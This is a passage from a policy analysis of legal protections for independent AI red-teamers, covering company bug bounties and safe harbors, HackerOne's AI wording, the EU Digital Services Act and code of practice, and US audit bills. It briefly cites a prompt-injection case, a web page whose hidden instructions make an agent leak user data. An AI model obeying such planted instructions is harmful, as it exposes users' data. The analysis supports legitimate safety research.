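Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope. In both, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that, in its "sole determination", was a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. But Anthropic also asks people to email it any jailbreaks they find, with enough detail to reproduce them. A researcher could follow this request and still have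 no clear promise that Anthropic won't object to how they found the jailbreak.

Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks in separate programs. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a program in which the company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works consistently across many topics. Participants tested an unreleased system of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

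In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security bugs. One example is a web page with hidden instructions that make a user's AI agent leak the user's data. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports rewards of up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, though OpenAI handles some in private campaigns. Successful applicants to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the arrangement is closer to invited testing than to a safe harbor.

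OpenAI's general disclosure policy, updated in November 2025, welcomes good-faith hackers but contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts. The policy refers them to OpenAI's bug bounty program for the detailed rules.

Google launched a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the program left out jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment problems because Google didn't think a reward program was the right way to deal with them. Google wants users to report them inside the product instead. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude findings that a product returns text or images that appear to be protected by copyright, for which Google has another reporting channel. Ruth's main project is almost exactly the kind of work that this second exclusion covers.

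The table shows these terms next to the standard wording for AI research that the bug bounty platform HackerOne introduced in 2026. Entries marked 2024 come from the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, and those companies may have changed their terms since.

| Company or wording | Security flaws only, or safety flaws too | Legal protection | Account protection | Who decides on good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
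| Anthropic | Security only in its general program; separate bounties for some jailbreaks | No legal action over research within the policy | No promise | Anthropic alone |
| OpenAI | Security and some safety flaws; general jailbreaks excluded | No promise in the disclosure policy, which refers to the bounty rules | No promise in the disclosure policy; appeals available in 2024 | Not stated in the disclosure policy |
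| Google | Security and some abuse; jailbreaks and copyright findings excluded | None (2024) | No appeals process (2024) | No safe harbor to apply (2024) |
| Meta | Security and privacy, including extraction of training data (2024) | For research within that scope (2024) | No appeals process (2024) | Meta alone (2024) |
| HackerOne's AI wording | Safety flaws too | No legal action, and a limited exemption from the terms | No express promise | Not the company alone, according to HackerOne's guidance |

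GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, treats security research under its bug bounty policy as authorised under the CFAA and the DMCA, offers a limited exemption from its site policies, and promises not to notify the police about good-faith violations. In its two policies, Anthropic promises only not to take legal action, and does not declare researchers' access authorised.

### A reporting system for AI flaws

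Longpre and a larger group of 34 authors returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They designed a reporting system around the promise not to sue, because the promise is little use to testers who don't know where to send their findings. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the proposals.

The system starts with a standard report form. Ruth would name the chatbot, record when she tested it, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identify the policy the output violates. She would also state how often the bad output appears, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. A prompt that produces a page of a novel in 400 of 500 attempts is a different problem from one that does so twice.

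Under this proposal, companies would adopt model legal wording and pay "flaw bounties" for safety problems as well as security bugs. They would set up a channel where testers can report a flaw anonymously and then discuss it with the developer, which a plain email address does not allow. They would not take legal action without evidence that the tester had broken the rules. Anthropic's wording gives testers less protection because it leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

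One proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports of flaws and pass them to everyone affected. A jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on others, and many products run on models that their users have never heard of. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one developer may leave its competitors vulnerable, but publishing the flaw would also alert attackers. A center could warn the companies privately, though the researcher would still need a safe harbor from each developer whose model they had tested.

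### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, so it can offer all of them the same legal text. On January 20, 2026, it announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It had introduced a similar text for security research in 2022.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to cover most red teaming. HackerOne's security text requires researchers to act "solely" for good-faith purposes. The AI statement omits "solely", which slightly reduces the risk for a tester who also hopes to publish an academic paper.

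A company that adopts the text agrees not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass the measures protecting the AI system. It also exempts the research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". If somebody else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith, but only if the researcher asks and the company has the information. The 2024 draft didn't include those two conditions, but it also didn't include the promise not to report researchers.

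Researchers may fall outside the protection if they demand payment before revealing a flaw, damage systems unnecessarily, take sensitive data, or train or duplicate a model to create a competing product. The last example, which the 2024 draft lacked, addresses the developers' worry about distillation without restricting Ruth, since she isn't building a chatbot.

A less obvious limit, which could affect Ruth more, is that the researcher must use the information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the system or its users. Her study of copied novels mainly helps authors, many of whom may never use the chatbot. She could reasonably argue that users also need to know when an answer is somebody else's text, because they could infringe copyright by publishing it, but a hostile company could dispute this.

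HackerOne also says in its guidance that a company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith, and may not remove the protection retroactively. Neither principle appears in the short statement that companies adopt. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne wants them to look to best practices and standards, but it names no arbitrator.

Anthropic ran a vulnerability disclosure program on HackerOne until May 2026. HackerOne's record lists the program as covered by the security safe harbor, but the program's own policy reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. A researcher in a dispute would have had to argue about which rule applied.

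It is hard to find a company that has adopted the AI version, and HackerOne's announcement named none. The announcement listed Anthropic as a customer, but both safe harbor fields were blank in the record of Anthropic's new bug bounty policy that May. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled their own research programs more tightly.

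### What a promise does for each of Ruth's tasks

Suppose the developer of Ruth's chatbot adopts HackerOne's AI wording in full. It has then given her permission to use its computers for testing and waived its claims against her. Permission is more valuable than a bare promise not to sue, because computer-access law depends on whether the access was authorised. The developer cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, but its public authorisation would make it awkward for the prosecutor to argue that she had none. The US Justice Department also has a policy against charging good-faith security researchers.

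The promise gives Ruth almost no protection for task (a), copying 1,000 texts into an evaluation corpus, because the developer can't waive the rights of publishers and authors. If a publisher sues, the developer can confirm that Ruth was doing research, which might help her explain why she copied the texts.

For task (b), the 50,000 prompts, the promise removes much of the risk. The developer cannot sue her for breaking a term against automated collection if the exemption covers her research. She would still need to check the rules of the individual program, because adopting the safe harbor does not change which systems a company allows people to test. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the makers of an automated testing tool, searched the policies of 590 HackerOne programs and found that 131 prohibited automated tools and only two expressly allowed them. Under Anthropic's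 policy, which doesn't use HackerOne's AI wording, researchers are to avoid tools that generate substantial traffic.

The researcher could also still lose access to her account during task (b). If the developer has exempted her from a term, it has little basis for suspending her for breaking it. But HackerOne's text contains no promise to keep accounts open, and an automated system could block her before anyone reads her explanation. The copyright owners could still object if the saved answers contain their work.

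The promise helps most with task (c), red teaming. Ruth can try jailbreaks without worrying that the developer will sue her for breach of contract, hacking or circumvention. She still has to obey criminal laws against generating certain images and videos, because Longpre and colleagues designed their safe harbor to protect only against civil claims. They wanted governments to provide clear guidance or separate safe harbors for criminal law. A novelist could also sue her if she published a long extract from their work in her report.

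If the chatbot connects to other companies' services, Ruth has no promise from those companies. For example, an AI agent may read her email through one company's service and book a flight through another's. OpenAI's safety program requires people who test its agents' connections to outside tools to obey third parties' terms. To test the whole system safely, Ruth might need a promise from every company involved.

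A researcher's freedom to publish depends on the developer's wording. Under the 2024 proposal, a researcher could normally publish after about 90 days. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but in its bug bounty policy it asks them to wait for written confirmation before publishing and sets no deadline for giving it.

### Whether companies will keep a voluntary promise

One objection is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to change its policy at any time, although the old version still applies to flaws that researchers have already disclosed.

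Suppose Ruth starts testing under a similar policy on March 3, the developer narrows it on March 20, and she reports everything on April 2. Her testing before March 20 complied with the policy then in force, but she disclosed nothing until after the change. HackerOne's AI text has a related gap, because it covers research "reported to us while this program is active". HackerOne's guidance would count against removing protection retroactively, and a US court might enforce a promise she had reasonably relied on. Reporting each flaw as she finds it would be simpler.

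Supporters reply that voluntary promises have worked in computer security. IBM, for example, promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy. HackerOne cites safe harbors at General Motors, John Deere, Britain's defence ministry and the US postal service. Standard wording makes it easier for researchers to understand their legal position, and a company that abandons it risks losing people who would otherwise report its bugs.

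Voluntary promises can also influence governments. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that industry needed to lay the same groundwork for AI that had helped persuade the Justice Department to stop charging good-faith hackers. On this view, a safe harbor partly serves to show officials that companies can tolerate uninvited testing.

But adoption in security has been less widespread than those examples suggest. By pwnkit's count, 171 of the 590 programs, or 29%, had adopted HackerOne's security safe harbor four years after its introduction. Some of the others may protect researchers with their own versions, but this still shows that a standard can be well known for years without most programs adopting it.

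The early record in AI is worse. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists reported that few had kept the pledge, and that few offered concrete protection for good-faith research.

The comparison with security is also weak because a company usually wants to hear about a bug that lets thieves into its database, so it can fix the bug and avoid a disaster, but Ruth's findings may be much less welcome. If she shows that a chatbot recites a novel, the developer may not be able to fix the problem quickly, and the novelist's lawyers can use her results in court. The developer therefore has less reason to protect her than to protect someone who finds an ordinary bug, and more reason to withdraw the promise once her results start to cost it money.

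HackerOne's default settings reflect that safe harbors are more established for security research than for AI research. Its security safe harbor applies to new programs unless the company asks HackerOne to remove it, while its AI safe harbor applies only if a company opts in.

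## The view that legislation should protect testers or give them access

A company that promises not to sue testers can change its mind, and its promise covers only its own products. Supporters of legislation argue that a statute would bind every developer, including those that have never promised anything, and that no developer could withdraw it after an embarrassing report. Unlike a company's promise, it would also bind prosecutors and courts.

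If Ruth qualifies for the EU's research exception, it already gives her this kind of protection against newspapers. People who favour legislation want her to have similar protection in her dealings with the chatbot's developer.

### A shield, a right of access and a duty to be evaluated

Laws on outside testing can do three things. A liability shield removes claims that a developer or prosecutor could bring against a tester, and it can limit account suspensions. A right of access requires a company to give researchers data, or at least let them collect it. A duty to be evaluated requires the developer to have outsiders examine its models or safety practices.

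Ruth would gain most from legal protection, because her paid account already lets her use the chatbot and her main worry is what the developer might do to her for testing it. A right of access could let her learn things she cannot see from outside, such as how often the chatbot recites novels to other users, but she would have to meet the law's conditions.

Requiring developers to have their AI systems evaluated doesn't directly help an independent researcher, because the developer would hire somebody else. It might weaken her position a little, since a developer with an official evaluator can more easily claim that it doesn't need uninvited ones. Yet most of the political effort has gone into such requirements. CalMatters reported in October 2026 that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

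### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

The EU has a strong right of access, but it is in a law about online platforms and search engines, the Digital Services Act of 2022. The act has special rules for services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services.

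For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks her affiliation, independence and data security, among other things. If she passes, she becomes a "vetted researcher", and the regulator in the country where the company is established requests the data on her behalf. Her project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or assess the company's response to them. The company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

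The Commission set detailed rules for this procedure in a delegated act adopted in July 2025. The act took effect that October, created an online portal for applications, and requires companies to publish an overview of the data researchers can request.

The rules for data that is already public on the service are easier to satisfy. No regulator has to approve the researcher first, and people at nonprofits can qualify as well as academics, which suits Ruth. The company must give access without undue delay.

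The Commission enforced this rule against the social network X in December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example by scraping, and its access procedure put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. If the decision stands, it will encourage uninvited researchers across the EU, because a company will have been fined partly for using its terms of service to keep them out.

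Article 40 covers only designated services, though, and chatbots don't fit neatly into the Act's categories. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. A chatbot can also come under the Act as part of a platform. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of building the chatbot Grok into X, a designated platform.

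Even designation might not help Ruth with her 50,000 prompts. A chatbot's answer to one user is arguably not public data, although Grok's public replies on X clearly are. Vetted access would be more useful to her, because she could ask for records of what the chatbot told other people. Her subject would probably qualify, since the Act's recitals include unauthorised use of copyright material as an example of illegal content.

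### The EU's code of practice for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, describes in detail how they can comply. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, combines a duty on providers to have their models evaluated with a right of access and limited protection for testers.

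Under Appendix 3.5, a company that signs the code must have qualified outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate a model's systemic risks. These evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company. They need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, far more than the few days that some invited testers have had.

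A company can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that the company may treat as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk from it. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption looks easy to abuse, because the company judges who is qualified.

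After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning text, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company must publish its selection criteria, so Ruth could find out what she would need to qualify. It may not train on evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which would remove one of the newspaper's objections to her pasting in its articles.

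The same measure prohibits "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account. The protection has five conditions:

- The evaluator does not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it.
- She does not intentionally access or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If she does access such data, she collects only what is necessary, does not pass it on, and deletes it as soon as she legally can.
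- She does not intentionally use her access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
- She does not use her findings to threaten anyone. Disclosing them under a policy and timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
- She follows the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the systemic risk.

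These terms are better for testers than most companies' voluntary promises. Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the usual 90 days, and the company doesn't get sole discretion to judge good faith.

However, the protection is for "the independent external evaluators", which in context means those the company has selected. Ruth could point out that the chapter's definition of "independent external" does not mention selection, but this seems a weak argument, because the protection follows directly from the paragraphs on choosing evaluators and giving them access. If the company rejects her application, she does not get this protection. It might well reject her because her subject, the recitation of novels, is not one of the four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful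 manipulation.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, though following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

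The code therefore gives testers more protection than a promise would, but less than a statute would. If a signatory closed a selected evaluator's account because she had published bad results, the EU's AI Office would have a reason to question the signatory's compliance. But Measure 3.5 gives the evaluator no legal claim of her own, and the AI Act has no equivalent ban on retaliation against outside testers.

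### Evaluation laws in American states

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California passed SB 53 in 2025. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to check. They think California still needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

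The law firm Cooley says in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits. The auditor examines the developer's compliance programme, which is different from trying to make its chatbot misbehave.

Massachusetts might require actual testing. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state Senate passed a provision in July under which independent evaluators would test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), an amendment Senator Rush offered that month, sets out how this could work. A large developer would need an outside evaluation at least every 120 days, on top of a yearly audit. Evaluators could use its most capable models, read unredacted documents and ask questions. They would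 publish their own reports, with limited redactions. The developer would pay them unless the state arranged other funding, but it could not make the payment depend on the results.

The amendment would also have the attorney general provide resources for new organisations that want to become evaluators, which could help Ruth's nonprofit. It probably would not protect uninvited testers. One clause would forbid developers to "discriminate against any person that has made a disclosure under this chapter". Taken literally, "any person" might include Ruth, but the clause is among the rules on whistleblowing employees, and a court would probably limit it to them.

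The provision may not become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the House's version has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30, and Mendelsohn notes that it lapses unless both chambers pass the same text by January 5, 2027.

Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies over the Massachusetts AI safety bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project side with Anthropic. OpenAI has asked legislators to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois instead.

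### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. The developer could restrict this access only as far as needed to protect its secrets, and the auditor would have to report any material restriction. Each violation of these rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

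The draft limits liability only for licensed auditors. If a model they had audited caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This would not help Ruth even if she had a licence, because she is worried about claims for breach of contract and hacking.

A less prominent part of the draft could help Ruth slightly by requiring the government to create a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report a "critical safety incident". The definition includes a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, so she could arguably use the channel to report a serious jailbreak. But the reporting rules would not stop the developer from suing her or closing her account over how she found it.

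Legislation can also be temporary. The draft's sections on transparency and auditing would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for the same period, and that one safety group thought the draft did too little.

In July Obernolte put forward a revised version on his own, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would limit the licensed assessments to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The bill is also fairer to auditors. Under the June draft, an auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky.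 The July bill would let the auditor keep its licence if it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer ignored.

Senate negotiators were working on their own draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

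All these measures concern evaluators whom a developer hires or a government licenses. The nearest American exception is a social media bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in 2023. It would have protected researchers from liability for automatically collecting public information from large platforms if they followed privacy safeguards. The bill expired at the end of that Congress, and a chatbot's private answers might not have counted as public information.

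| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Testers it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | In force for designated services | Access to data | Vetted researchers and, for public data, other eligible researchers |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary | Outside evaluation, access, and no retaliation | Evaluators whom the company selects |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted | Disclosure, without an outside audit | None directly |
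| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Yearly audit | Hired auditors |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | In negotiation with the House | Outside testing for catastrophic risks | Hired evaluators |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Audits twice a year, with immunity for the auditors | Federally licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill from July | Licensed assessments for the largest developers, yearly audits for others | Licensed assessors and hired auditors |

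### The safe harbor in "Frontier AI Auditing"

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends statutory protection for people like Ruth. The paper is mainly about auditors with deep access to AI companies, but it also calls on policymakers and developers to protect good-faith safety research. It offers principles for a safe harbor rather than a draft law.

The paper discusses risks to both auditors and independent researchers. A small auditing firm may refuse to examine the riskiest systems because it could not afford a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. The immunity in the June House draft would not protect the firm, since a fall in share price is not a loss from a catastrophe. Researchers without a contract fear account suspensions and legal threats.

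The safe harbor would protect good-faith testing "under disclosed rules of engagement", meaning published rules on what testers may do. Its protection depends heavily on who writes those rules. If each developer wrote its own, it could exclude jailbreaks, as most bug bounties do now. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could refer to best practices from a new body that supervises AI auditors. This body would be modelled on the one that oversees American firms that audit company accounts. Ruth would be much safer under its rules than under a developer's.

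Testers would have to disclose flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and avoid conduct that would "independently violate applicable laws". The last condition needs careful drafting, because if unauthorised access to a computer counted as a violation, a developer could defeat the safe harbor by making the accusation it is supposed to prevent. On a sensible reading, Ruth would lose protection for something like generating illegal images, but not for ignoring a ban on automated prompts. It is less clear how the condition applies to copyright. If a publisher claimed that her corpus infringed its rights, the developer might argue that she had also lost her protection against the developer, so a good statute would keep the two disputes separate.

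The protection would shield testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, as long as their testing was legitimate and consistent with best practices. This clearly improves on HackerOne's standard wording, which includes no promise about accounts.

A tester would be protected only if she showed that she had met the conditions, and a court or other body could settle any dispute afterwards. As with voluntary promises, review after the fact works for lawsuits but is too slow for account suspensions. A statute would also have to empower someone to order an account reopened within days, and the paper's principles don't provide for that.

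Brundage and colleagues also warn of a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within an audit's scope. Suppose an auditor wrongly concludes that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and somebody then uses it to build one. If the law shields the auditor for following best practices and the developer for passing the audit, the victims have nobody to sue. The danger is much smaller with Ruth, because she doesn't certify that anything is safe. A shield for uninvited testers could therefore be simpler than one for auditors, which makes it a little odd that the June House draft protects only auditors.

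### Cost, licensed auditors and abuse

OpenAI objects to the Massachusetts provision because "fragmented oversight" around the country might require a developer to undergo three evaluations a year for one state, an audit for another and a licensed assessment for the federal government. Supporters can reply that a well-designed law would accept one evaluation for several purposes, and that the FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive requirements for companies that spend billions. A single federal law would also reduce the duplication, but if it broadly overrode state laws, it might remove any state protection for testers.

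Poor evaluations also waste money. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), cautions that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Requiring an evaluation every 120 days does not solve this. This difficulty is a reason to want many testers with different methods, including some whom the developer didn't choose. Protecting them would be fairly cheap, since the developer's main cost would be paying staff to review suspended accounts.

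Critics of mandatory audits also ask who would be qualified to do them. When Illinois legislators debated their bill, Senator John Curran complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then clarified who could conduct the audits. TechNet, a technology industry group, still worried that without national standards, private auditors would make highly subjective judgments.

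Licensing addresses that complaint but gives the government power over the auditors. Under the House proposals, a Commerce Department official would decide who gets or loses a licence. An administration could use this power to favour friendly firms or punish one whose findings it disliked. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint the members of a supervisory body, so that no single government controls it. Auditors could also become too close to the companies that pay them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the industry.

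Legal protection based on a tester's conduct largely avoids this problem because nobody has to select the testers. The law can protect Ruth without anyone deciding whether she is good at her job, and readers can judge her results for themselves.

The most serious objection to such a shield is that it could be abused. Courts could reject extortionists and distillers who claimed to be researchers, just as under a voluntary safe harbor. But a company can correct a badly worded promise in a day, while a legislature may take years to correct a statute. If a distiller found a loophole that kept thousands of its accounts open, every developer would be exposed to it until the legislature closed it.

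Legislators could reduce this risk by putting the basic protection in the statute and leaving the technical limits to a regulator. The regulator could decide, for example, how many prompts a registered tester may send each day, and lower the number if distillers began to register. The EU took a similar approach in Article 40, where the Act creates the right to data and the delegated act sets out the detailed procedure. Criminal liability would have to be addressed separately, probably by changing computer-access law, because a regulator's rules on accounts would not bind a prosecutor.

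## Who counts as a researcher

Ruth runs a three-person nonprofit and has no university post or government licence. Some laws protect only people who belong to certain kinds of organisation, while others protect anyone who tests for an acceptable purpose or behaves responsibly while testing.

Supporters of the four positions disagree about whether to define researchers by who they are or by what they do. Developers who want testers to ask permission focus on identity, while supporters of safe harbors focus on conduct. Those who rely on existing exceptions can cite examples of both, since the EU's research exception depends on who is copying and Japan's depends on the purpose of the copying. Supporters of legislation are split between protecting licensed auditors and protecting anyone who tests in good faith.

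### Research organisations in EU copyright law

Under Article 2(1) of the 2019 directive, a research organisation is a university, a research institute or "any other entity" whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that involves research. It must do its research on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. The recitals mention public funding, national laws and public contracts as signs of such a mission.

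Ruth's nonprofit can probably meet this definition, which sets no minimum size and does not require accreditation. The harder condition to meet is that research must be the primary goal. If she spent most of her time campaigning for authors and ran tests to support the campaign, a publisher could argue that research was secondary. Her nonprofit's founding documents should therefore name research as its main purpose.

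An organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. The recitals refer to control through a structural position, such as that of a shareholder or member. In the LAION case, Kneschke argued that Stability AI had this kind of control over the nonprofit, but the Hamburg Regional Court found that he had not shown it. Ruth can still tell a developer about a flaw 90 days before she publishes, because the developer sees her results early but has no control over her nonprofit.

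The recitals also encourage partnerships between research organisations and companies. *Mine your own business* (De Bruijn, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the University of Amsterdam, explains that a company can rely on the exception in such a partnership if the research stays non-commercial and the research organisation keeps decisive control. The brief warns that it is unclear how far the company may then use the results. An auditing firm that lent its software to a university would probably be covered, but its position would be less secure if it planned to sell the findings.

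The brief lists independent researchers, journalists and small companies among those Article 3 leaves out. A small company acting alone might qualify if it reinvests all its profits in research, though very few do, so the brief slightly overstates the point when it says the exception can never apply to one. German law also protects individual researchers who have no commercial purpose, which the directive does not require.

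People outside these groups can still rely on Article 4, but rightsholders can opt their works out. Margoni and Kretschmer (2022), in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, consider this insufficient. They think nobody should need an exception to extract information from a protected work, so it would make no legal difference who does it.

### Vetted researchers and American universities

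To be vetted under the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher must be affiliated with a research organisation as defined in the 2019 copyright directive. Under the Act's recitals, these organisations can include civil society organisations that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and publish the results free of charge. The conditions on independence and funding apply even to researchers who want only public data.

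The United States has the strictest test of who counts as a researcher. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from Section 1201, the ban on breaking technical locks, and since 2021 the exemptions have covered text and data mining of e-books and films. The researcher must be affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education, though students and technical staff can do the work at the researcher's direction. The institution must own the copies or have a licence with no time limit. A public library does not qualify by itself, and neither does a research nonprofit like Ruth's.

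### Tests of purpose and conduct

A tester need not belong to an organisation to meet Britain's test of non-commercial research or Japan's test of non-enjoyment use. In Britain, however, a tester's employer and funding may be evidence of a commercial purpose.

Fair use also depends partly on purpose, and the American statute lists research, scholarship and news reporting as examples. But who the user is also matters, because the statute distinguishes commercial uses from nonprofit educational ones and limits its waiver of statutory damages to certain institutions.

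Good faith in a safe harbor depends mainly on what a tester did, so a commercial tester can qualify and a professor can fail.

### Five testers compared

The table applies these tests to five people or organisations that want to compare a model's outputs with protected works. The nonprofit is METR, which runs on donations. The company is the London firm from earlier sections, but its clients are now AI developers. The artist, like the one whose account Midjourney kept suspending, is looking for copies of her own pictures. The row for vetted researchers assumes the model is part of a service that the Digital Services Act covers.

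| Test | University lab | METR | Company paid by developers | Journalist | Artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU research organisation | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| EU vetted researcher | Yes | Possibly | No | No | No |
| US exemption for mining | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UK non-commercial research | Yes | Probably | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Japanese non-enjoyment use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
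| Purpose under US fair use | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Helps |
| Good faith in a safe harbor | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |

METR would probably count as a research organisation if it did its copying in the EU, because the directive does not require an organisation to be based there. OpenAI's staff had to approve what METR posted about GPT-5.6 Sol, but a right to approve one report does not give OpenAI control over METR. That approval requirement could be a bigger problem if METR applied to become a vetted researcher, since a regulator would have to be satisfied that METR was independent of commercial interests. In Britain, METR's research is probably non-commercial as long as no developer pays for it.

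When a company tests AI models for money, its purpose weighs both for and against fair use. Measuring a model is very different from reading a book, which favors the company, but the work is commercial, which weighs against it. The company could probably also show good faith if it tested a model without an invitation and reported what it found. It would lose the protection of good faith if it offered to reveal a flaw only to developers that hired it.

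A journalist's research for a newspaper that sells subscriptions looks commercial under British law. A reporter at a nonprofit newsroom such as CalMatters has a better argument that the research is non-commercial, though no court has settled the point. Safe harbors usually come with a 90-day wait before publishing, which is tolerable for an academic paper but can ruin a news story. A reporter who publishes sooner may lose the protection.

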